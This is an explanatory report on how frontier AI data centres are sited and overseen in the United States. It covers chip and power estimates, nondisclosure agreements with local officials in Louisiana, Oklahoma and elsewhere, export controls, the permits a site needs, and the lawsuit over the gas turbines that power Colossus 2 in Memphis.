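# Public oversight and secrecy in the buildout of frontier AI infrastructure

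## What is being built, who knows about it, and what oversight requires

A frontier data centre is a site with enough AI chips and electric power to train or run the most capable AI models. A few companies, mostly American, began building such sites around 2024, in places like Memphis, Tennessee, and New Carlisle, Indiana. The largest now have the power capacity of a city. Builders and governments sometimes withhold the name of the buyer, often the identity of the customers, and almost always the methods behind the models. Residents, electricity customers, investors, legislators and foreign governments each want to know some of this, for different reasons. Public oversight depends on how much they can find out and what they can do once they know.

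### The parts of a frontier data centre

These sites need a lot of land. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres, according to the trade publication DataCenterNews. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates to more than 450 soccer fields. Epoch AI is a research group that studies the AI industry, and many of the public figures on these sites are its estimates. Companies build where they can get hundreds of megawatts of power quickly, from the grid, from gas turbines near the site or from both. The site can be a continent away from its users, because a model takes far longer to write an answer than the answer takes to travel. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include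 238 of them.

The computing equipment uses nearly all of that electricity. The chips that do the heavy arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Engineers pack the chips this tightly because the chips must exchange data constantly, over a network that lets thousands of them work on a single model. The dense packing concentrates heat, so in most new sites a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside. New Carlisle instead cools its equipment directly with air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

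A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The weights are computer files, so someone could copy arguably the most valuable thing in the data center over a network, without removing any equipment.

By the end of November 2026, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware alone, at 1,246 megawatts (MW), and its chips as equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used for comparison. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That ranking, from early November, still listed New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW.

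These are fairly rough estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual values. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW, so even the top two sites could be in the wrong order. The upward trend is clearer, as the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

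Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had capital expenditures of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). For 2026, the companies' own guidance at the end of October added up to $720–740 billion, including more than $210 billion spent in the third quarter alone (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of the 2026 total and Microsoft for about $170 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for warehouses, but AI is driving the increase.

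### The parties

New Carlisle shows who takes part in such a project. Amazon is the developer and supplies the chips. Its Annapurna Labs unit designed them with Anthropic's engineers, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the tenant, and Indiana Michigan Power is the utility. Local government decides how the land may be used, and environmental regulators rule on air permits for the generators.

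At the national level, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the interstate US grid. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on AI chips. Host governments have their own requirements for sites abroad. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to a report from a small outlet, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

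Other sites divide the roles differently. In Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In Memphis, the landlord, SpaceXAI, competes with its main tenant, Anthropic. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all the capacity of the older Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and it shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Anthropic committed up to $120.5 billion for these arrangements, a sum that became public through the prospectus for its share offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). So "whose data centre is it?" can have several correct answers, and a developer can give one and withhold the others.

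### What oversight requires

To oversee a project, someone outside it needs information about what it does, standing to judge it, and the power to impose consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a permit. Standing means a recognised role that obliges the people in charge to hear the overseer's judgment and answer it.

An invented example shows how each can be missing. A large data centre opens in Ashby County. Its permit limits how much water it may pump from its wells, and in a dry summer it pumps twice that amount.

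- The county water board has the duty to enforce the cap and the power to shut the wells. But the meter readings go only to the operator, which treats them as a trade secret. The board has standing and power, and lacks information.
- The electric utility can tell from the load on the pumps that the wells are running day and night, and it could cut the supply within the hour. But its contract obliges it to deliver power, and the law gives it no say over water. It has information and power, and lacks standing.
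- The county then appoints a hydrologist as official reviewer. She may read the meters, and the operator must answer her findings in writing. She finds the breach, the operator sends a polite reply, and the pumping goes on, because she cannot fine anyone and the terms of her post forbid her to pass the readings to anybody else. She has information and standing, and lacks power.

Once the county changes one clause to let her send the readings to the water board, the pumping stops, although the public still has not seen any of the readings. This is delegated oversight, in which a few authorised people see what the public may not. It can work, but the residents of Ashby County must now trust the board, and they cannot tell if it stops looking.

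Overseers can also use their power over a project to get information, if they act early enough. *Transparency*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group that favours much stricter rules for data centres, gives the example of Mooresville, North Carolina, where commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it. The guide urges councils to require the names of the companies involved, the water and energy figures and the tax breaks in the application itself, and to reserve the right to revoke the permit later. As a way to keep leverage, this seems sound, because a council has less to bargain with once it has approved a project. But the guide acknowledges that some developers apply before they have a tenant, so they cannot yet tell the council who it will be.

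### Who imposes secrecy, who can lift it and what a breach costs

Most of the secrecy around data centres is commercial confidentiality imposed by private companies. They use contracts, including nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local officials, or rely on trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because rivals lack it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reported that developers still comparing sites want to protect the identities of potential tenants, their financing plans and the details of their engineering plans.

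The company can lift this secrecy whenever it likes, and the law can sometimes lift it against the company's wishes. The AI Now Institute cites an Oregon lawsuit over a newspaper's access to records of the water used to cool a Google data centre. Opponents of release argued that the records held trade secrets, but Oregon's public-records law requires even real trade secrets to be released when the public interest calls for it. Disclosure law can still leave gaps. Anthropic's public prospectus blacks out the total of its computing commitments, and IBTimes UK gives outside figures of at least $518 billion over a decade, which Reuters took from an earlier confidential draft, and up to $807 billion, which MarketWatch calculated on a different basis. Someone who breaks a confidentiality contract risks a lawsuit for damages and probably their job. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime in the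 United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

Classification is secrecy that a government imposes on information whose release it judges harmful to national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows only officials with specific authority to classify information, and only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it. An official's wish for secrecy is therefore not enough to classify a company's own records about an AI data centre that it built with its own money, though work that the company does for a secret government programme can be classified. The official who classified the information, or a successor or superior, can declassify it, but the company cannot. A leaker can lose a security clearance, and for some disclosures the Espionage Act allows ten years in prison.

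US export controls require a licence before certain technology goes to certain places, people or uses, but they do not forbid disclosure in general. Giving a controlled design to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if both people are in an office in California. BIS can permit the transfer by granting a licence. Unlike classification, export regulations exempt information that is already published, with narrow exceptions. A company may therefore be free to post a design on the open web but not to email it privately to an engineer in Beijing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

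Export controls can also force companies to disclose information. A BIS rule on chips and related software and technology for foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not disclose this, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The customer list then reaches a supplier and possibly a government, but not the public.

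A chip design for a military customer may be a trade secret, export-controlled and classified at the same time. The company's consent to release it removes only the trade secret restriction.

### What can be hidden, and from whom

People can hide particular facts about a site this large, but not its existence. Thousands of construction workers from many firms pass through it, and the cooling equipment usually shows up in satellite images. At the conference Saxena covered, Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, called such a project the "worst kept secret ever".

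| What can be hidden | Who normally knows | Who wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or buyer | The developer, its lawyers, officials under an NDA | Residents, landowners, competing towns |
| Power and water use | The operator, the utility, the water supplier | Residents, electricity customers, grid planners |
| Chip count | The chip owner, the supplier, often the tenant | Investors, rivals, export-control officials |
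| Customers | The operator, and each customer for its own contract | Investors, BIS, campaigners against particular uses |
| Security design | The operator's security staff and some contractors | Tenants, security agencies, attackers |
| Model weights | A limited group inside the AI company | Rivals, foreign intelligence services, outside testers |
| Training methods | The AI company's researchers | Rivals, foreign governments, safety researchers |

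A good reason for keeping one kind of information secret often doesn't apply to another. A developer comparing sites wants to hide its name and shortlist from competing towns, but that reason ends once it has chosen a site. The reason for hiding the security design lasts as long as the building stands, because an intruder could use a floor plan at any time. A thief who copies the model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, which is why there are proposals for graded security levels specifically for weights. None of these reasons applies to water use. Someone trying to steal a model would learn almost nothing from how many gallons the site used in July, and residents who ask for that figure don't need access to the weights.

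Companies disclose some details of their data centers and withhold others when it suits them. While preparing to sell shares, SpaceX published chip counts and power figures for Colossus 2, including a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft also gave the cost of housing the chips in the first two clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX's reasons for removing that figure are not public.

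The best reply available to a defender of broad secrecy is that information in one row can reveal information in another. SpaceX's figures imply about 1.9 kilowatts per processor. Anyone who learns the power capacity of a similar site can divide by that number to estimate its chip count fairly well, and from the chip count estimate an upper limit on the models the site could train. An official with a sound reason to hide the chip count therefore has some reason to hide the power capacity too. But hiding capacity achieves less when outsiders can already estimate it, as Epoch AI does from images showing the number and size of the fans on the cooling units. Those images don't show water meter readings or customers' names. Epoch AI concedes that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes does not know who is using the chips inside.

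## Nondisclosure agreements and concealed buyers in data-centre siting

A satellite can photograph a data centre only after construction has started. By then, public bodies have often voted on the land, the water supply and the tax breaks. Residents who want to influence those votes depend on documents and on what officials will tell them, but developers often ask the officials to sign nondisclosure agreements first.

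### From code name to public vote

The order varies and some projects skip a step, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. A developer or consultant asks a town about a site, under a code name. Louisiana has had a "Project Gondor" and a "Project Fast and Furious", according to The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026). The first questions are about spare electricity, water and sewer capacity. Residents hear nothing, and the officials may not know who is asking either. Mike Fina of the Oklahoma Municipal League explained in the Tulsa Flyer that companies typically give their names only after a town has passed this first check and signed an NDA.
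2. Another company may stand in for the buyer. In Claremore, Oklahoma, the firm that signed the NDAs, IPI Management, turned out to be preparing the way for the developer Beale Infrastructure. The city council later contracted with a shell company, one that exists mainly to sign or own things on another's behalf. Residents can read a shell's name on an agenda or a deed, but it tells them little.
3. Officials sign the NDA, and from then on they can't answer questions. Abigail Whittington of Shreveport, Louisiana, heard a rumour of a data centre in November 2025 and asked her mayor and several state legislators about it. She got no answers until 23 February, when the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project.
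4. The company briefs council or board members in private. Residents get no notice and no minutes.
5. The two sides negotiate tax breaks and utility contracts, and the council may hold preliminary votes. In May 2025 Claremore's council approved an equipment agreement with the shell company, signed a utility agreement and formed a committee on tax incentives. Residents could attend, but nothing on the agenda pointed to a Beale data centre, according to The Frontier, an Oklahoma news outlet. The plans became public in December.
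6. The council or board votes on the project itself. Residents can now usually see what is planned and speak against it, although the buyer may still be anonymous and the main terms are already on paper.

NDAs don't explain all of this silence. In June 2025, Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres that later became the site of a Google project. The law didn't require the city to notify the neighbours, and they found out afterwards. The city manager didn't sign his NDA until October, and he said that in June the city knew of no definite plans, only that a developer hoped to attract a data centre.

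### How common the agreements are

The best count of these NDAs comes from Virginia, the largest hub for data centres in the United States. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent freedom-of-information requests to every locality there with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data-centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

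News reports sometimes give this figure as 25 of 31 projects, as Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* did, but the survey counted localities. A county with ten data centres and one NDA counts the same as a county with one of each, so the share of projects under an NDA could be well below 80%. The survey is also biased towards undercounting, because the researchers could count only the agreements that localities disclosed. King George County had been "largely unresponsive" at an earlier stage of the work, according to FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. The survey is good evidence that NDAs are normal in Virginia, but it doesn't show how many of those projects would have gone differently if they had been public.

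Reporters from the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations requested records from Louisiana Economic Development (LED), the state agency that recruits businesses. By March 2026 they had found at least 50 public officials who had signed NDAs since Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. They later counted at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials. That count includes NDAs that a state representative signed for a Hyundai steel mill and the lieutenant governor signed for a golf tournament, so it is not the number of data-centre NDAs. It may also miss agreements that companies drafted themselves, as Meta did for its Hyperion data centre.

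No elected official signed an NDA with LED in the last four years of the previous governor's term. Susan Bourgeois, the agency's secretary, called the change since then a "very intentional decision".

Some legislators have also signed "general" NDAs, which cover any LED project and have no end date. Many of them sit on committees that discuss bills that could benefit such projects. Bourgeois said these members could not discuss LED's projects if colleagues asked about them in the legislature. This seems worse than a mayor keeping quiet about one site. Delegated oversight fails here because these legislators have promised not to raise what they learn in the one place where they could act on it.

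### Rapides Parish and Project Blue

Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, is building a $3.6 billion data-centre campus in Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. The campus will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. Michigan Public reported that some people at Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency, signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in December 2024. Members of the state-created board that negotiated the deal signed theirs in January 2026. At least five state senators and the parish assessor also signed. The project's code names were "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

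The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting on 23 April 2026. The state announced the project in May, and residents jeered at a town hall in June, about 18 months after the first NDAs. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, said that he and others had heard rumours in late 2025, but that officials either said nothing when asked or told them the details were confidential.

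At the town hall, officials and company representatives said that an outside study had found the environmental impact would be negligible. They then acknowledged that the public would not see the study. Applied Digital may have good reason to protect some of its contents, such as engineering details, but it could redact those. Residents cannot check the finding without the data and assumptions behind it.

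It is also unclear who was responsible for telling the public. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, said Applied Digital required the NDAs. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said his company generally defers to local officials on how to involve the public. Both statements can be true, in which case no one was responsible.

In Tucson, Arizona, the name of the company behind a data-centre project called "Project Blue" became public before the last vote on it. The supervisors of Pima County, which surrounds the city, approved their part of the project in 2025. About a month later, someone mistakenly sent a local journalist a document naming the company as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (Garofalo, 2025) reports that the supervisors said they had not received relevant information about the end user, the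 environmental impact or the effect on utilities before they voted. Pat Garofalo works on state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns to ban these NDAs. The news report he cites describes the document as a county memo from 2023. If so, someone in the county government knew Amazon's name for about two years while the elected supervisors, who could have refused the project, did not.

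The leak mattered because the project still needed the city's approval. In August 2025, after heavy public opposition, the Tucson City Council unanimously rejected it. *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*, an issue of Garofalo's newsletter Boondoggle, presents the secrecy as a key reason for the defeat. But Project Blue would have been the largest customer of Tucson Water, which serves a desert city, and residents could well have defeated it over its water use even if they had known about Amazon from the start.

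### Why an NDA works even when the law overrides it

Public bodies in Oklahoma cannot use contracts to avoid the state's open-records and open-meetings laws, according to D.A. Jeremy Telman, a law professor who reviewed several of the NDAs. In an October 2025 memo, Wagoner County assistant district attorney Reginald Armor wrote that such agreements conflict with both laws and are probably unenforceable, and that individual commissioners can't bind the county anyway. No county official signed after that. In Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, commissioner Larry Padora did sign an NDA, after his solicitor advised that it was pointless because anyone could obtain it through a records request. Padora still didn't disclose that the buyer was Amazon until after the announcement, Huangpu reported in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*.

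Open-records laws give people a right to documents, but they generally don't require officials to answer questions, and a spoken briefing may leave no document. People also have to suspect that a record exists before they ask for it, which is harder when an NDA makes its own existence confidential, as Claremore's did.

Open-records laws commonly let agencies withhold trade secrets, and some protect other business information. An NDA between Sand Springs and Horizon Land Development expressly left the Open Records Act in force, but it required the city to notify the company before answering a request so that the company could claim an exemption.

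A promise of secrecy can strengthen such a claim, at least under federal law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts "confidential" commercial information. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery stores' food-stamp revenue. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, which an NDA clearly provides.

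That ruling doesn't govern a town's files, which come under state law, and states can set a stricter test. In Telman's view, the choice of a site is not a trade secret, "just a plan". If so, an agency that can withhold only trade secrets would have to release it, but under a test like the one in *Argus Leader*, the plan might well qualify as confidential.

Enforcing the right to see public records takes time and money. The Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply a planned Google data centre in Botetourt County, but when a local news outlet asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). In Louisiana, a judge ruled that Ascension Parish had not met its legal burden for withholding its NDAs, and the parish appealed, according to Louisiana Voice's *The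 battle continues to rage over the legality of NDAs* (2026). Governor Landry has also signed a law that lets officials ignore records requests without consequences, according to Type Investigations' *Gag order* (2026). An NDA that would lose in court can therefore still keep information secret until after the vote, and the developer may not need secrecy beyond that.

Open-meetings laws usually require notice and public access only when a quorum meets, typically a majority of the members. On a five-member board, a majority is three, so a developer can brief every member without a public meeting by seeing two on Monday, two on Tuesday and the last on Wednesday.

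Developers did much the same in Claremore and Coweta, Oklahoma, where they briefed members of public boards and commissions one or two at a time. In one email obtained by The Frontier, Claremore's economic development director offered to contact a single county commissioner "to avoid quorum prompting a meeting notice". In another, city manager John Feary urged Beale to speak privately with members of the local tax-incentive district before its first public meeting. He did not want that meeting to become an open discussion of the project, and he had been watching Tulsa County, where the outcry over another data centre had lasted more than three hours. Feary says Claremore followed the open-meetings and records laws, and it may have. But the emails are unusually direct evidence of motive, and in them he was worried about public outcry rather than competitors.

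### The defence, and a parish that did without

Bourgeois says that without NDAs, LED's work "just doesn't happen". This is true only if companies' reasons for secrecy are strong enough that they would walk away without an NDA.

Competition over sites is the most common reason. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says that land prices can change if others learn which site a company wants. That is surely true, but the money the company saves comes from local landowners. Companies also don't want one state to know what another is offering. Garofalo argues that this kind of secrecy pushed offers into the billions when Amazon was choosing a second headquarters in 2018, because no bidder knew what the others were doing. Open bidding might have gone just as high, but it is hard to see what a state gains by not knowing the other offers.

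Companies have good reason to protect engineering drawings as trade secrets, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide that a data centre is planned.

Cummins's main reason is the risk of insider trading. Applied Digital's shares trade publicly, so news of a new campus is "material non-public information" that could move the share price. An official who bought shares because of it, or tipped off a relative, could break the law without realising it. This argument has some merit, particularly for a smaller company. It is weaker for Amazon, whose $12 billion project in Shreveport equals about 5% of the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026 alone. Announcing the project earlier would remove the problem just as well, because the news would then be public.

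Bourgeois also argues that NDAs bring more officials into the discussions, and earlier. Craig High's experience partly supports this. High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, refused to sign one for Talen Energy, never got his meeting, and learned only months later that the company was planning a data centre. But Talen had made the NDA a condition of meeting him. The mayor of Shreveport, who recently signed his first NDA, says he had taken part in business discussions as mayor without one. And what officials learn under an NDA doesn't help residents much if the officials can't repeat it. Bourgeois advises communities that don't want data centres to zone against them in advance, but they would have to do so before anyone had told them about a project.

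West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre, and parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use NDAs. The parish put the project's documents on its website, including the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal with the company. Havard thinks an NDA makes sense only if a company is going to share proprietary information. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives, but they can look up what the incentives are.

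This refutes the claim that such projects can't happen without NDAs, since West Feliciana's is nearly three times as expensive as the one in Rapides. But it is only one project, and nobody has counted the developers who avoid a parish like Havard's, so it doesn't show that openness has no drawbacks. State officials may also have kept the project confidential at an early stage, since by March 2026 at least one official for every parish in Louisiana had signed an LED agreement, though not necessarily for a data centre. Developers also have reason to fear publicity, which does stop some projects. In Coweta, where the city manager had signed an NDA in May 2024, residents packed the meetings once they knew about the data centre, the planning commission voted against it in January 2026, and Beale dropped it in March. But the fact that a project failed because residents understood it is a weak reason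 to withhold information from them.

### Limits, bans and pledges

After Project Blue, Pima County changed its policy so that NDAs expire 90 days before any vote by a county body, and the county must then disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Garofalo adds that the county's NDAs can no longer cover a project's use of public resources such as power and water. The policy still allows secrecy while a company compares sites. Diorio suggests similar limits for the industry, on either how long NDAs last or which topics they cover.

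Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep information about large data centres (100 megawatts or more) from the public. Any such agreement would be void, according to WBOC, a local broadcaster. The Senate passed the bill 20–0 and the House 37–3 in June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). It is unclear whether Governor Matt Meyer has signed it. It is not among the four data-centre laws in CoastTV's *Gov. Matt Meyer enacts sweeping data center cost and energy laws*, or among the bills he signed on 2 and 3 September, as listed in the Office of the Governor of Delaware's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026).

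Miller (2026) reports in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced such bills, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by 21 August. Miller points to opposition from business groups. The Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 4548* (2026) would also have required a local government that signed a forbidden NDA to publish it, a useful provision where the agreement's existence was itself secret.

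In August 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data-centre projects, but only for the agencies he oversees. Huangpu had found at least eight such agreements through records requests. A member of Shapiro's cabinet had signed one with Amazon, and township and county officials, whom the ban doesn't cover, had signed others.

Some companies have also pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice, and OpenAI in November, with narrow exceptions for confidential business information. Saxena points out that these pledges cover agreements between the company and public officials, but not always those signed by partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state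 agency.

The Rapides deal is a useful test of all these measures, because so many different people signed.

| Measure | Likely effect if it had applied in Rapides |
|---|---|
| Pima County's policy | Full disclosure by 23 January 2026, the month when the board's members signed their NDAs |
| Delaware's bill | LED's NDAs void, and probably the board's; the senators' own agreements possibly untouched |
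| Pennsylvania's order | No NDAs at LED; the senators, the assessor and possibly the board still free to sign |
| The three companies' pledges | None, because the NDAs were with Applied Digital |

The last row describes a common situation. Beale in Claremore, IPI Management before it and Applied Digital in Boyce are all intermediaries between the town and the eventual user of the chips. A pledge by the eventual user does not affect an NDA signed before that user joined the project. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed data centre says that several possible users are interested and that the developer will partner with one of them once it has zoning approval.

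A bill from Pennsylvania state representative Joe Ciresi would limit a state tax exemption to data centres that pledge not to use NDAs, whichever company negotiates. The state House passed it 171–31, and it then went to the Senate Finance Committee. To close the gap, the pledge would also have to cover agreements that a contractor signed before the data centre applied for the exemption.

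## The permissions a data centre needs and who can refuse them

Residents of West Feliciana Parish can read the signed deal for their data centre, but reading it doesn't give them the power to refuse the project or set conditions on it. In the United States, several bodies each hold part of that power, and most can refuse a project only on narrow grounds.

### The decisions and who makes them

The order varies, but a large project usually needs most of these:

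| Decision | Who decides | On what grounds | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board, advised by a planning commission | Fit with the land-use plan, noise, traffic, effects on neighbours | Speak at the hearing; in some states, force a referendum; nearby owners can sue |
| Tax incentives | State legislature for sales tax; local bodies for property tax | Promised investment and jobs | Speak at the hearing; rarely any appeal |
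| Utility contract and tariff | State utility commission, or the utility's own board if it is public or a cooperative | Whether rates are fair to all customers | Comment or join the case; appeal to a court |
| Grid connection | The utility and the grid operator | Whether the grid can carry the load, and who pays for upgrades | Comment on the general rules, but seldom on one project |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Emission limits and pollution controls | Comment, appeal, or sue the owner |
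| Water permits | State agency for discharges; for supply, a state agency or local utility | Water quality and available supply | Comment and appeal; rights over supply vary by state |

Public opinion counts most in rezoning. Courts in most states treat rezoning as a political choice and uphold the council's decision unless it was arbitrary, so a council can turn a project down largely because residents don't want it. But if the zoning code already allows data centres on the land, there is no vote, and staff only check that the plans meet the code. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, approved them this way in many areas until its supervisors ended the practice in March 2025. Where officials signed NDAs before a rezoning vote, they may have been hearing the company's case for months before residents get a few minutes each to speak.

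Refusing a tax break doesn't forbid a data centre, though it can lead the developer to build elsewhere. It is hard for a town to judge what it would get in return for granting one. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle's representatives promised Abilene 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement. The Texas Tribune reported that running the campus would take about 100 people.

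A utility generally has to serve any customer in its territory who pays, so a utility commission can rarely refuse a data centre, but it can decide what the data centre pays. If a utility builds lines and plants for a data centre that then uses half the power it asked for, other customers may have to cover the difference through their bills. A large-load tariff, a price schedule for very big customers, shifts that risk back to the data centre. In 2025 Ohio's commission required new data centres above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, used or not, for up to 12 years. A site that signs up for 200 MW and draws 80 MW would pay for 170 MW.

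Engineers who study a grid connection have no reason to consult the neighbours, but approval can still carry useful conditions. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, makes applicants pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept that the operator may cut them off in an emergency, and prove that they control a site. In November 2026, staff at the state's utility commission proposed a standard contract that would also require data on water and energy use and let regulators audit it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A regulator that controls the connection can therefore demand figures that residents have struggled to get, although the regulator receives them first.

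A plant that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant needs an air permit before construction starts. If the plans meet the rules, the agency generally has to grant the permit, however many people object. But if a plant seems to be breaking the law and the regulator won't act, the federal Clean Air Act lets residents sue the owner themselves, as happened over the turbines that power Colossus 2 in Memphis.

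### The Memphis turbines

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened Colossus 1 in south-west Memphis in 2024, before the grid could fully supply it. The company made up the difference with trailer-mounted gas turbines, which it ran without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary and therefore exempt. In spring 2025 the mayor said only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposes the turbines, then took thermal images from an aircraft that showed 33 hot turbines. In July the county issued a permit for 15.

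There is less independent evidence about the air itself, and it conflicts. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they ran for only two days and left out ozone, the main component of smog. TIME reported that summer that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site 79% higher than before it opened. Peaks can vary a lot, though, and an average would be a better guide to what people breathe over a year.

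xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The data centre is in Memphis, but Mississippi's environmental regulator decides on the turbines' air permit, and Memphis residents can't vote in Mississippi elections.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, represented by SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice. In its complaint, the NAACP alleges that the company installed and ran at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, without the required permits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). It estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives higher figures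 of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These may cover more turbines, since the article reports 59 in July.

These figures are all estimates of potential emissions, not measurements. The federal threshold for a major new source is 250 tons of a pollutant a year for most plants and 100 for others. Even if the plaintiffs overestimated the nitrogen oxides sixfold, the plant would still exceed the threshold.

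The company replied that the turbines need no permit because they are mobile. Mississippi's regulator had written in July 2025 that it understood the turbines to be mobile and temporary because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. A turbine that sits on its trailer beside the same power plant for a year affects the same neighbours as one bolted to the ground, though the exemption makes sense for a builder with a portable generator, who shouldn't need a new permit at every site. The company also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they let private groups do the executive branch's job.

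Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October 2026 and let the case go forward. She hasn't found that the company broke the law, but it has lost what looked like its main defence. The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction was still pending when she ruled. Earlier in October the court had also refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case. The department had argued that the company's operations are crucial to US military operations, according to Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*.

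In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which Tom's Hardware says could take at least a year. By then some of the turbines could have run for two years, unless the court stops them first. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act was about $124,000 a day per violation in 2025. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, which courts rarely do, the penalty would be about $1.2 billion a year, compared with a cost of roughly $47 billion for Colossus 2. A company in a hurry might well pay that, so an injunction matters much more here than a fine.

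### How a higher level of government can take over

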